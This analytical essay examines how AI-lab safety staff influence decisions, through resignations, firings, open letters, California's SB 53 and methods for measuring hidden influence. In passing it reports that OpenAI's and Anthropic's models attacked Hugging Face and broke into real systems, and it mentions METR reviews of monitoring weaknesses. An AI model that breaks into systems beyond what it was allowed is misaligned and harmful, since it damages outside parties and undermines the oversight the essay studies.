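Ignored warnings about dangers that never appeared are missing too. OpenAI's executives may have received dozens of such emails, and may have been right to go ahead in most of those cases. The two employees look wise partly because of hindsight. Their warning was still reasonable, since nobody had to make a prediction about Hugging Face to see that a company should monitor its newest models.

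Companies create a bias in the other direction by choosing which successes to announce. OpenAI once withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing. According to thezvi, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the model was "well loved" and that withdrawing it slowed the company down. The public knows about this decision because OpenAI described it, but there is no public account of who first asked for the withdrawal or whether anyone senior resisted. Even the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the Wall Street Journal, hours before OpenAI confirmed it.

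The bias makes it impossible to estimate how often warnings succeed, but it distorts the order of events at one company less. OpenAI's executives did not act on two employees' concerns about monitoring when the tests were on a tight schedule. After the attack, the company accepted delays and a large computing bill to greatly expand monitoring. The executives had by then seen what could happen, though the employees' argument had hardly changed.

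## Staff who spoke in public, resigned or were dismissed

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring kept their complaint inside the company. Other staff have warned the public, either while still employed or as they left. OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers who say they were only doing their jobs.

### The departures of 2024

Safety staff were leaving OpenAI before Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had left earlier that year (Fortune, 2024). In April, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously worked on it, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the firings, wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

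OpenAI's exit agreements used to bar former employees from criticizing the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after they became public. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and they asked for safe ways to take those concerns to boards, regulators and outside experts.

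Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The criticism was fair, but the confidentiality agreements they were protesting may have covered those details.

### A letter that executives could sign

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

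The AI workers who signed the letter covered in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter, so employees who signed alongside their own leaders were hardly dissenting.

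*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed the letter. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. More than nine in ten employees at each company had not signed, whether because they disagreed, worried about their jobs or hadn't heard of the letter.

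The wording helped attract so many senior people. thezvi praised the signatories for choosing "pacing" over "pause" and for leaving out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean hacking to a reader and human extinction to a signatory. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and that the number of people who signed justified it.

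Some signatories went much further in personal statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary. Such statements are probably easier to make when a few hundred colleagues have signed something milder.

The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI described its training pauses. The attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain both, and it probably also persuaded some people to sign the letter. Federal intervention began before the letter appeared. By then, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to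 comply with export controls.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so he was not one of the company's safety staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

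He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

Coxon was an unusual whistleblower because he didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular act of wrongdoing. His case also doesn't show that quiet work at Anthropic fails, because four months is too short to try it properly and the decisions that worried him most had not yet been made.

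### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for a superintelligence. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." A third safety researcher at Anthropic, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

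This may not be tempered radicalism, because Hubinger's and Marks's cause may not conflict with Anthropic's dominant culture. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is no more alarming than Amodei's, and if Marks is right that more senior employees are more worried, fear of AI is part of that culture.

Their statements were still bolder than most of the tactics Debra Meyerson described. A public company's executives rarely want senior staff to say publicly that they have no plan for the main danger, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares within weeks. But neither man asked the company to stop training its next model, at least in these posts. A better test of the tempered radical model would be the case of a senior researcher who publicly opposed a particular release and still had influence over the next one.

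Speaking openly avoids one problem with quiet work. An employee who has published her estimate of the risk can't gradually persuade herself that she never held it, and colleagues can hold her to it. But speaking openly doesn't prevent the kind of domestication George Ball experienced.

### What followed Coxon's warning

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and about one million for the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and had led the work he was worried about, so rank and expertise don't explain the difference.

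Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, who wanted AI whistleblowers to appear while the council considered new safeguards (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

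The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the larger claim that the post got Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune to support the same bill. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. Cruz had spent much of the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI, so his support was a real change. But this account appeared four days after the post, and senators from two parties seldom agree on a bill that quickly. They had probably begun negotiating earlier, and the post may have made the bill easier to announce.

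Since Sharma's resignation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real systems, and more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned days before Coxon that AI was entering a dangerous phase (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). The public had also turned against data centers, largely over issues such as electricity prices. Lichtenberg cites a poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought building them rapidly was not a good thing.

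Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, and a small accident, such as who shares a post first, can start it. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma, and the next researcher to resign can't count on reaching 100 million readers.

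Both Lichtenberg and The News International emphasize that staff still working at Anthropic backed Coxon. Their support plausibly mattered, because a company can't as easily write off a departing employee as disgruntled when the head of its alignment science team agrees with him. If so, people who leave and people who stay can help each other. With only one such case, nobody can tell how much of the response came from Hubinger's reply and how much from the summer's accidents.

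Altman's promise about access for outside evaluators addresses a complaint from Senator Blumenthal much more directly than it addresses Coxon's. On September 9, Blumenthal's office (2026) had published a letter to OpenAI suggesting that the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. Altman made his promise four days after Coxon's post, but the timing alone doesn't show that the post prompted it.

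### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson's departure is better evidence of the limits of working from the inside, because he had tried it for longer. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He later told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

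Robinson wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, which have backup systems so that one person's mistake does not become a disaster. He did not think new laws alone would be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

His complaint fits Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremony, since a company can publish a report with every launch and still leave its staff too little time to act on what they find. He was in a good position to know, but he also shares responsibility for those reports, which gives him some reason to blame the culture around them.

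The essay appeared after OpenAI had begun its second training pause and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't have caused those decisions, which were the company's most cautious of that autumn. OpenAI could cite both as evidence of a careful culture, but Robinson could answer that nuclear plants are expected to be cautious before they have accidents.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and it also described a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the three published their letter on October 8, OpenAI repeated the accusation and added that the firings "were not about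 safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three deny wrongdoing, and their explanations differ:

- Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, says the company told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
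- Balesni had also discussed the commitments on models' reasoning with people at other companies. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking information for The Information's September 1 article about Astra. They mention rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

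As of October 9, OpenAI had not said publicly what information each person mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said there had been a number of violations and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. An employer can have good reasons to withhold such details, including the privacy of the people it fired and the sensitivity of the information, but outsiders then have only the researchers' account of what happened.

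The main factual dispute is about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. A dated copy of the rules would help settle this. It would also help to know whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs, because a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively, against people it finds troublesome.

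The timing fits both accounts. The firings came about a month after METR's critical report and three weeks after Blumenthal's letter, which might have given executives a motive to punish whoever had helped METR. The article about Astra also appeared at the start of September, and a leak like that would lead most companies to investigate who had shared what.

The three say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), describing a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, and the people making it have a grievance. But the firings could frighten staff even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what to avoid, so their safest course is to stop talking to outside evaluators. The letter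 includes a request that OpenAI set out how staff may work with such organizations, which would be useful whichever side is right.

Korbak and Balesni were not campaigners when they lost their jobs. They say they worked through approved channels and that Balesni understood that senior people supported him. If so, quiet methods did not protect them. OpenAI says they mishandled information it had entrusted to them. In either case, safety staff who rely on outside allies would be wise to get written permission for what they share.

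### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from punishing employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain dangers to certain people. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

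Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with similar safety duties who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

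This is valuable protection for a safety researcher who writes to her manager, but it covers little of what the people in this section did.

| Act | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Emailing executives about unmonitored tests | Probably, if the sender's job covers such risks and the danger is specific enough |
| Coxon's public post | Probably not, because he trained models and addressed the public |
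| Hubinger's and Marks's replies | Probably not, because they addressed the public |
| Korbak's messages to METR | Probably not, because METR is a private organization |
| Balesni's talks with board members and executives | Possibly, if he was reporting a specific danger or a breach of the act |

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of the law, and training a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 doesn't require managers to agree with a warning, so a company could protect the person who sent it and still run the test on schedule.

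## How to judge influence that leaves no public record

Staff who resign or lose their jobs over safety usually leave a public record, but a researcher who persuades a manager over lunch to add a test may leave none, especially if she lets him present the test as his own idea. She gives away the credit deliberately, because people defend ideas they think are their own. So if nobody can name anything a safety team has changed, the team may have achieved nothing, or it may have let others take credit for its work.

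Secrecy also makes influence easy to claim. Felix Kersten, the personal physician of SS head Heinrich Himmler, said after the war that he had saved the Dutch people from mass deportation. The Dutch monarchy honored him for it, and Time credited him in its obituary with saving three million people. The historian Louis de Jong later concluded that the deportation plan had never existed and that many of Kersten's documents were forgeries. But Swedish archives confirm that Kersten was an intermediary in negotiations that saved hundreds of Norwegian and Danish prisoners, so dismissing his whole story would also have been wrong.

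Political scientists have a similar problem when they study lobbyists' influence. One compared the task to "searching for a black cat in the coal bin at midnight." Dür (2008) was more optimistic. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, he compared three methods and thought that researchers could correct some of one method's biases by adding another method.

### Asking people who had influence

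The simplest method is a survey. Researchers ask groups how much influence they had, ask them about each other, or ask expert observers. Respondents can consider private phone calls as well as public campaigns, so their answers may cover influence that left no documents.

A survey measures only what people believe about influence, or want others to believe. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. Experts have less at stake, but they tend to remember prominent cases and repeat accepted views.

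Testimony about a safety researcher's influence is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. A researcher who has stayed for years at a company she distrusts has a strong motive to believe that she makes a difference there. Her managers might exaggerate the safety team's influence to a regulator and play it down to investors. But if a product manager who resented a delay says that she caused it, he probably isn't flattering her.

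### Comparing what people wanted with what they got

Another method, preference attainment, compares each group's wishes with the final decision. It can detect secret influence because the researcher only needs to know what people wanted and what happened. Researchers can also apply it to many decisions at once, so a few coincidences matter less.

The main weakness of judging influence by whether people got what they wanted is that they can get it for other reasons. Cautious staff at OpenAI presumably welcomed the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but the summer's incidents and the model's commercial faults might explain the decision without any pressure from staff. This method can also miss real influence. A team that asks for a month's delay and gets none may have stopped the company from launching two weeks early.

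Judging influence by how close the result is to what each person wanted also favors people who ask for little. Suppose a company plans no delay, one researcher wants 100 days, another wants ten, and the company waits 14. By this measure the second researcher has more influence, because the result is four days from her goal and 86 days from the first researcher's, but the first may have done more to move the company. Dür thinks this bias may explain why one such analysis of the 1992 climate convention gave the United States much less influence than the European Union or Japan.

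Counting victories also ignores differences in how much issues matter. A group that wins on only 20 percent of issues might be winning on every issue it cares about. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall) later confirmed with simulations and European data that the choice of measure affects the findings. An AI developer could therefore make its safety team look strong or weak by choosing how to count.

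### Reconstructing the decision

Process tracing means looking for the steps between a cause and its effect. A researcher studying a safety team would find out what the team wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, and whether the decision reflected the team's request. She would also look for evidence for rival explanations, such as a customer's complaint shortly before the company changed its decision.

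People often exert influence in private, so evidence for one of these steps is likely to be missing. A strict researcher may then conclude that the team had no influence, when she has only failed to find a source. She will also have to rely on interviews, which have the same problems of memory and motive as surveys. And she may have no standard for how much influence counts. For example, a group of oil companies opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and prevented it. The case study still judged the group not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

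Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Using both is sensible, but he has no general rule for what to believe when the two methods give different results.

Evaluators of public programs developed a related method called contribution analysis, which Mayne (2001), in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis*, proposed as a way to build a credible account of what a program contributed to a result. TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide from a British education research center, lists four conditions for such a claim. Applied to a researcher who says that she got a new test adopted, they would be:

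- There is a plausible account of how her proposal could have led to the test.
- She did what the account requires, such as sending the proposal to the people who decide.
- Evidence confirms that the expected steps happened.
- The evaluator has examined other causes, such as a new law or an accident at a competitor, and has either ruled them out or acknowledged their share.

According to BetterEvaluation, the search for rival explanations distinguishes contribution analysis from similar methods. Someone evaluating her own work is more likely to skip this step than any other.

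Contribution analysis leaves open how strong the evidence has to be. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, criticize existing methods of this kind for giving evaluators no guidance on that question. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combine process tracing with contribution analysis to make evaluators more confident that a program had an effect, but they don't measure the effect's size. An evaluator could therefore be nearly certain that a researcher contributed to a delay without knowing whether the researcher added one day or twenty.

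### Valuing small wins

Some problems have no final solution against which to measure progress. For these, Termeer and Dewulf (2018) propose in *A small wins framework* to evaluate the small wins along the way. The evaluator first identifies the wins and judges their worth, then analyzes whether they have set off processes that spread or deepen the change, and finally feeds the results back into policy.

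The second step is the most useful for AI safety, because a result can meet Weick's definition of a small win and still lead to no further change. If a safety team gets one group of engineers to record the dangers their tests could have missed, an evaluator would check a year later whether other groups had copied the practice. Copying alone wouldn't show that the practice was useful, since a useless form can also spread.

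*Small wins for grand challenges* applied the idea to 17 Dutch initiatives for removing plastic pollution. The processes that should have spread the wins reinforced each other but were generally too weak to transform existing practice, and institutional barriers were the hardest to overcome. Many small wins may therefore not add up to a large change.

Termeer and Dewulf acknowledge that their framework clashes with hopes of solving such problems quickly and completely, which they consider unrealistic. They may be right about plastic waste, but an evaluation that counts only progress can't show whether a safety team will finish before a particular model arrives.

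### Matters that never reach the agenda

All these methods are easiest to use when there is a decision to study. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued in *Two Faces of Power* that people also exercise power by keeping a matter from coming up for decision. They called this nondecision-making in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. For example, a town council may never discuss air pollution because every member knows that the town's largest employer would threaten to leave. The council's voting record would not show the employer's influence, because there was no vote.

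Executives can use their power over the agenda against safety staff. If nobody is allowed to put a pause on the agenda, the minutes will never show that managers rejected one. President Johnson's advisers did something similar when they gave him only one serious option on Vietnam.

Safety staff can have the same power over others. A product manager might drop a plan to let an AI agent move customers' money because he expects the safety team to object. The team has then prevented a risk without sending an email, and may not know about it. A respected team could have most of its influence this way, and it would seem to have less to do as its influence grew.

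Claims that a safety team prevented a bad plan are hard to refute, because there is no limit to the bad plans it might have prevented. An evaluator should ask for some trace of the plan, such as an abandoned draft or a withdrawn budget request. She could also ask product managers, without mentioning safety at first, which ideas they gave up in the past year and why. If several of them name the safety team, its influence is probably real. It would also help to know whether a competitor with a weaker safety team launched the same product.

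### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with new evidence. It requires estimating the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The evidence matters only to the extent that these two chances differ.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a staff member changed a company's policy. Suppose also that influence of this kind leaves no public record 90 percent of the time, and that there is never a record when there was no influence. In 1,000 similar cases, the staff member would have changed the policy in 300, and 270 of those would have no record. The other 700 would have no record either. The staff member therefore changed the policy in 270 of the 970 cases without a record, or 28 percent, so finding no record should lower the evaluator's estimate by only two percentage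 points.

Suppose instead that the evaluator finds a dated memo that the staff member wrote before the policy, and the policy uses the memo's distinctive wording. She estimates a 40 percent chance of finding such a memo if the staff member changed the policy and a 5 percent chance if not. Out of 1,000 cases, that gives 120 of real influence and 35 coincidences, so her confidence rises from 30 to 77 percent. If there is also no public record, her confidence is 76 percent.

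In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) uses a similar example, in which one organization may have influenced another's strategy. The first three columns of the table describe her evidence and illustrative estimates. The last two apply those estimates to the same starting point of 30 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
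|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| The second organization had confidential early drafts | 70% | 15% | 67% | 13% |
| Large amounts of text are identical | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

Broad agreement between a person's proposal and the final policy is weak evidence that the person influenced it, since many people may have had the same idea, but a lack of agreement almost rules influence out. Identical text is much stronger evidence of influence. Befani advises evaluators to look as hard for evidence that could disprove a claim as for evidence that could prove it. Evaluators who like a theory tend to underestimate how easily the same evidence could arise if the theory were false.

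The result for the memo depends heavily on the 5 percent chance of coincidence. If the staff member and the policy's drafters had both read the same outside report, shared wording would be much more likely without any influence. If the chance were 15 percent, the memo would raise confidence only to 53 percent. The number of proposals matters too. Someone who writes ten different proposals, each with a 5 percent chance of matching the policy by luck, has a 40 percent chance that at least one will match, so an evaluator needs to see the proposals that failed.

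Not finding a memo is evidence only if someone has searched the right files. With the estimates above, an evaluator who has searched them and found nothing should lower her confidence to 21 percent, but a journalist who has never had access to them has no reason to change his.

### What the archives showed about the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy consulted a group of advisers known as ExComm for 13 days, until the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Later accounts gave two participants, Adlai Stevenson and Robert Kennedy, reputations that archival evidence has since changed.

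In December 1962 the Saturday Evening Post portrayed Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser who had wanted to trade American missile bases for Soviet ones. It didn't mention that President Kennedy had secretly agreed to such a trade by promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) cites an archived interview in which one of the article's two writers recalled that Kennedy had seen the passages about Stevenson before publication. A White House aide offered to clear Stevenson by leaking parts of his secret memos, but Kennedy chose to send him a sympathetic letter and leak that instead.

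The full record of the trade took about 27 years to emerge. At a 1989 conference in Moscow, the former Soviet ambassador to Washington shared the cable in which he had reported the offer. Theodore Sorensen, a former Kennedy aide, then confessed that he had removed the deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir while editing it.

Stevenson's own memo also survives. On October 17, the second day of the crisis, he wrote to the president that "the existence of nuclear missile bases anywhere is negotiable," according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Kornbluh thinks that Stevenson contributed greatly to the outcome and that Kennedy followed nearly all of his initial advice.

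The archives confirm that Stevenson gave the advice early and that Kennedy later did much the same thing, but not that Kennedy did it because of Stevenson. The historian Sheldon Stern notes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that the president had already raised the possibility of a trade himself by the first weekend. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly proposed one on October 27. Trading missiles for missiles was a fairly obvious idea, so the match between the memo and the policy is weaker evidence of Stevenson's influence than identical wording would be.

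Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, presented himself in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, as a voice for restraint who supported a blockade instead of an attack. The White House's secret recordings of ExComm's meetings, which Stern was the first person outside ExComm to hear, contradict this. Robert Kennedy kept pressing for an invasion after the date on which he claimed to have supported the blockade.

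One document had seemed to support him. His papers contained a remark from the first day that bombing Cuba would "kill an awful lot of people," and a biographer quoted it as proof that he was a dove from the start. On the recording, he was arguing that bombing was too weak and that the United States should invade. The biographer was a careful historian with a genuine quotation from the time, but he misread it because he didn't have the rest of the conversation. An AI researcher's memo could be misread in the same way if nobody kept the replies.

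### Records that would keep the company's secrets

AI developers can't wait 27 years to learn whether their safety staff have any influence. Several kinds of evidence would help them judge this sooner without making confidential information public.

Staff could keep sealed, dated logs of what they proposed, to whom, and what happened next. The log can stay on the company's computers. To prove later that nobody has altered it, a researcher can run it through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string of characters and produces a completely different string if even a comma changes. She then gives only the string to someone outside the company, who can't work out the text from it. Before hashing the log, she should add some random characters to each entry so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents, and number the entries so that she can't hide the failures.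 She would still need written permission to send the string.

Predictions are useful because they record what people expected before they knew the result. Before each release review, a colleague who doesn't know whether the researcher will object could write down the chance of the model being released on schedule. Suppose these estimates average 80 percent for the ten releases the researcher then opposes, but only three happen on time. If the estimates were right, there would be less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of three or fewer on-time releases. This wouldn't prove that she caused the delays, because she may object mostly to models with flaws that everyone else notices too.

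A trusted third party, such as a university or a law firm, could hold exit interviews with everyone who leaves the company. It would ask each person which decisions safety staff changed and which warnings managers rejected, and publish only totals. These would help correct the bias in press reports toward ignored warnings. People who leave are probably unhappier than those who stay, so the interviewer should also speak to some current employees. It should publish only after enough people have answered, since readers could work out who said what from a total based on three departures.

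Outside assessors with access to internal documents could check who first suggested a safeguard. They could report, for example, that staff had asked for it five months before an incident, without describing how the safeguard works. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will sometimes give outsiders deep access, though METR was looking for weaknesses in monitoring, not the origin of decisions. The company chooses what assessors see, and assessors who hope to return have a reason to soften their criticism.

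Court disclosure depends less on the company's goodwill. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally make the other hand over relevant documents, and a judge can keep trade secrets out of public view. But this happens only if somebody sues, often years after the decision. The lawyers will also look for documents that help their clients, so they may pass over the warnings that managers heeded.

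### What recording costs

Records released years later can reveal disagreement that votes don't show. The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years. Only 6.93 percent of its votes from 1976 to 2018 were against the decision. But Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, used the transcripts to find members who spoke like those who voted no, and concluded that members often had reservations they didn't vote on. In May 1998, for instance, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed argued for tighter policy and then voted to leave rates unchanged.

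The same committee provides evidence on how recording affects people. Its members knew that staff taped the meetings but believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that transcripts had survived, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them. Greenspan had feared that publication would make the meetings "nearly unproductive," according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017).

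He was partly right. Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that publication changed members' incentives to dissent. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that meetings became more scripted and less interactive. Compared with experienced members, newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, used less dissenting language when the committee discussed what to do. But they brought more numbers and covered more subjects when it discussed the economy, and they gained influence over what their colleagues talked about. Hansen and colleagues think the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

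Safety staff may have more to lose than central bankers. A log of objections identifies the people who objected, and an executive who obtained it could use it to decide whom to dismiss. A court could also order its disclosure in a case unrelated to safety. Junior researchers would have the most reason to stop writing things down, or to stop objecting. A log that can be opened only in narrow circumstances should cause less fear than transcripts that will certainly be published, but nobody has tested this on safety staff.

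Keeping records can also make people seek credit. A researcher who knows that an assessor will count her proposals may make more of them. To have the log show she was right, she may object to a release that she expects to go ahead anyway. She may also become less willing to let a manager think one of her ideas was his. If he later learns that she kept a record of it, he may not listen to her again.

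A company could limit this damage by recording which proposals changed a decision without naming who made them. Outsiders could then judge whether its safety team has influence, but a researcher could not use the record to judge whether she was right to stay.
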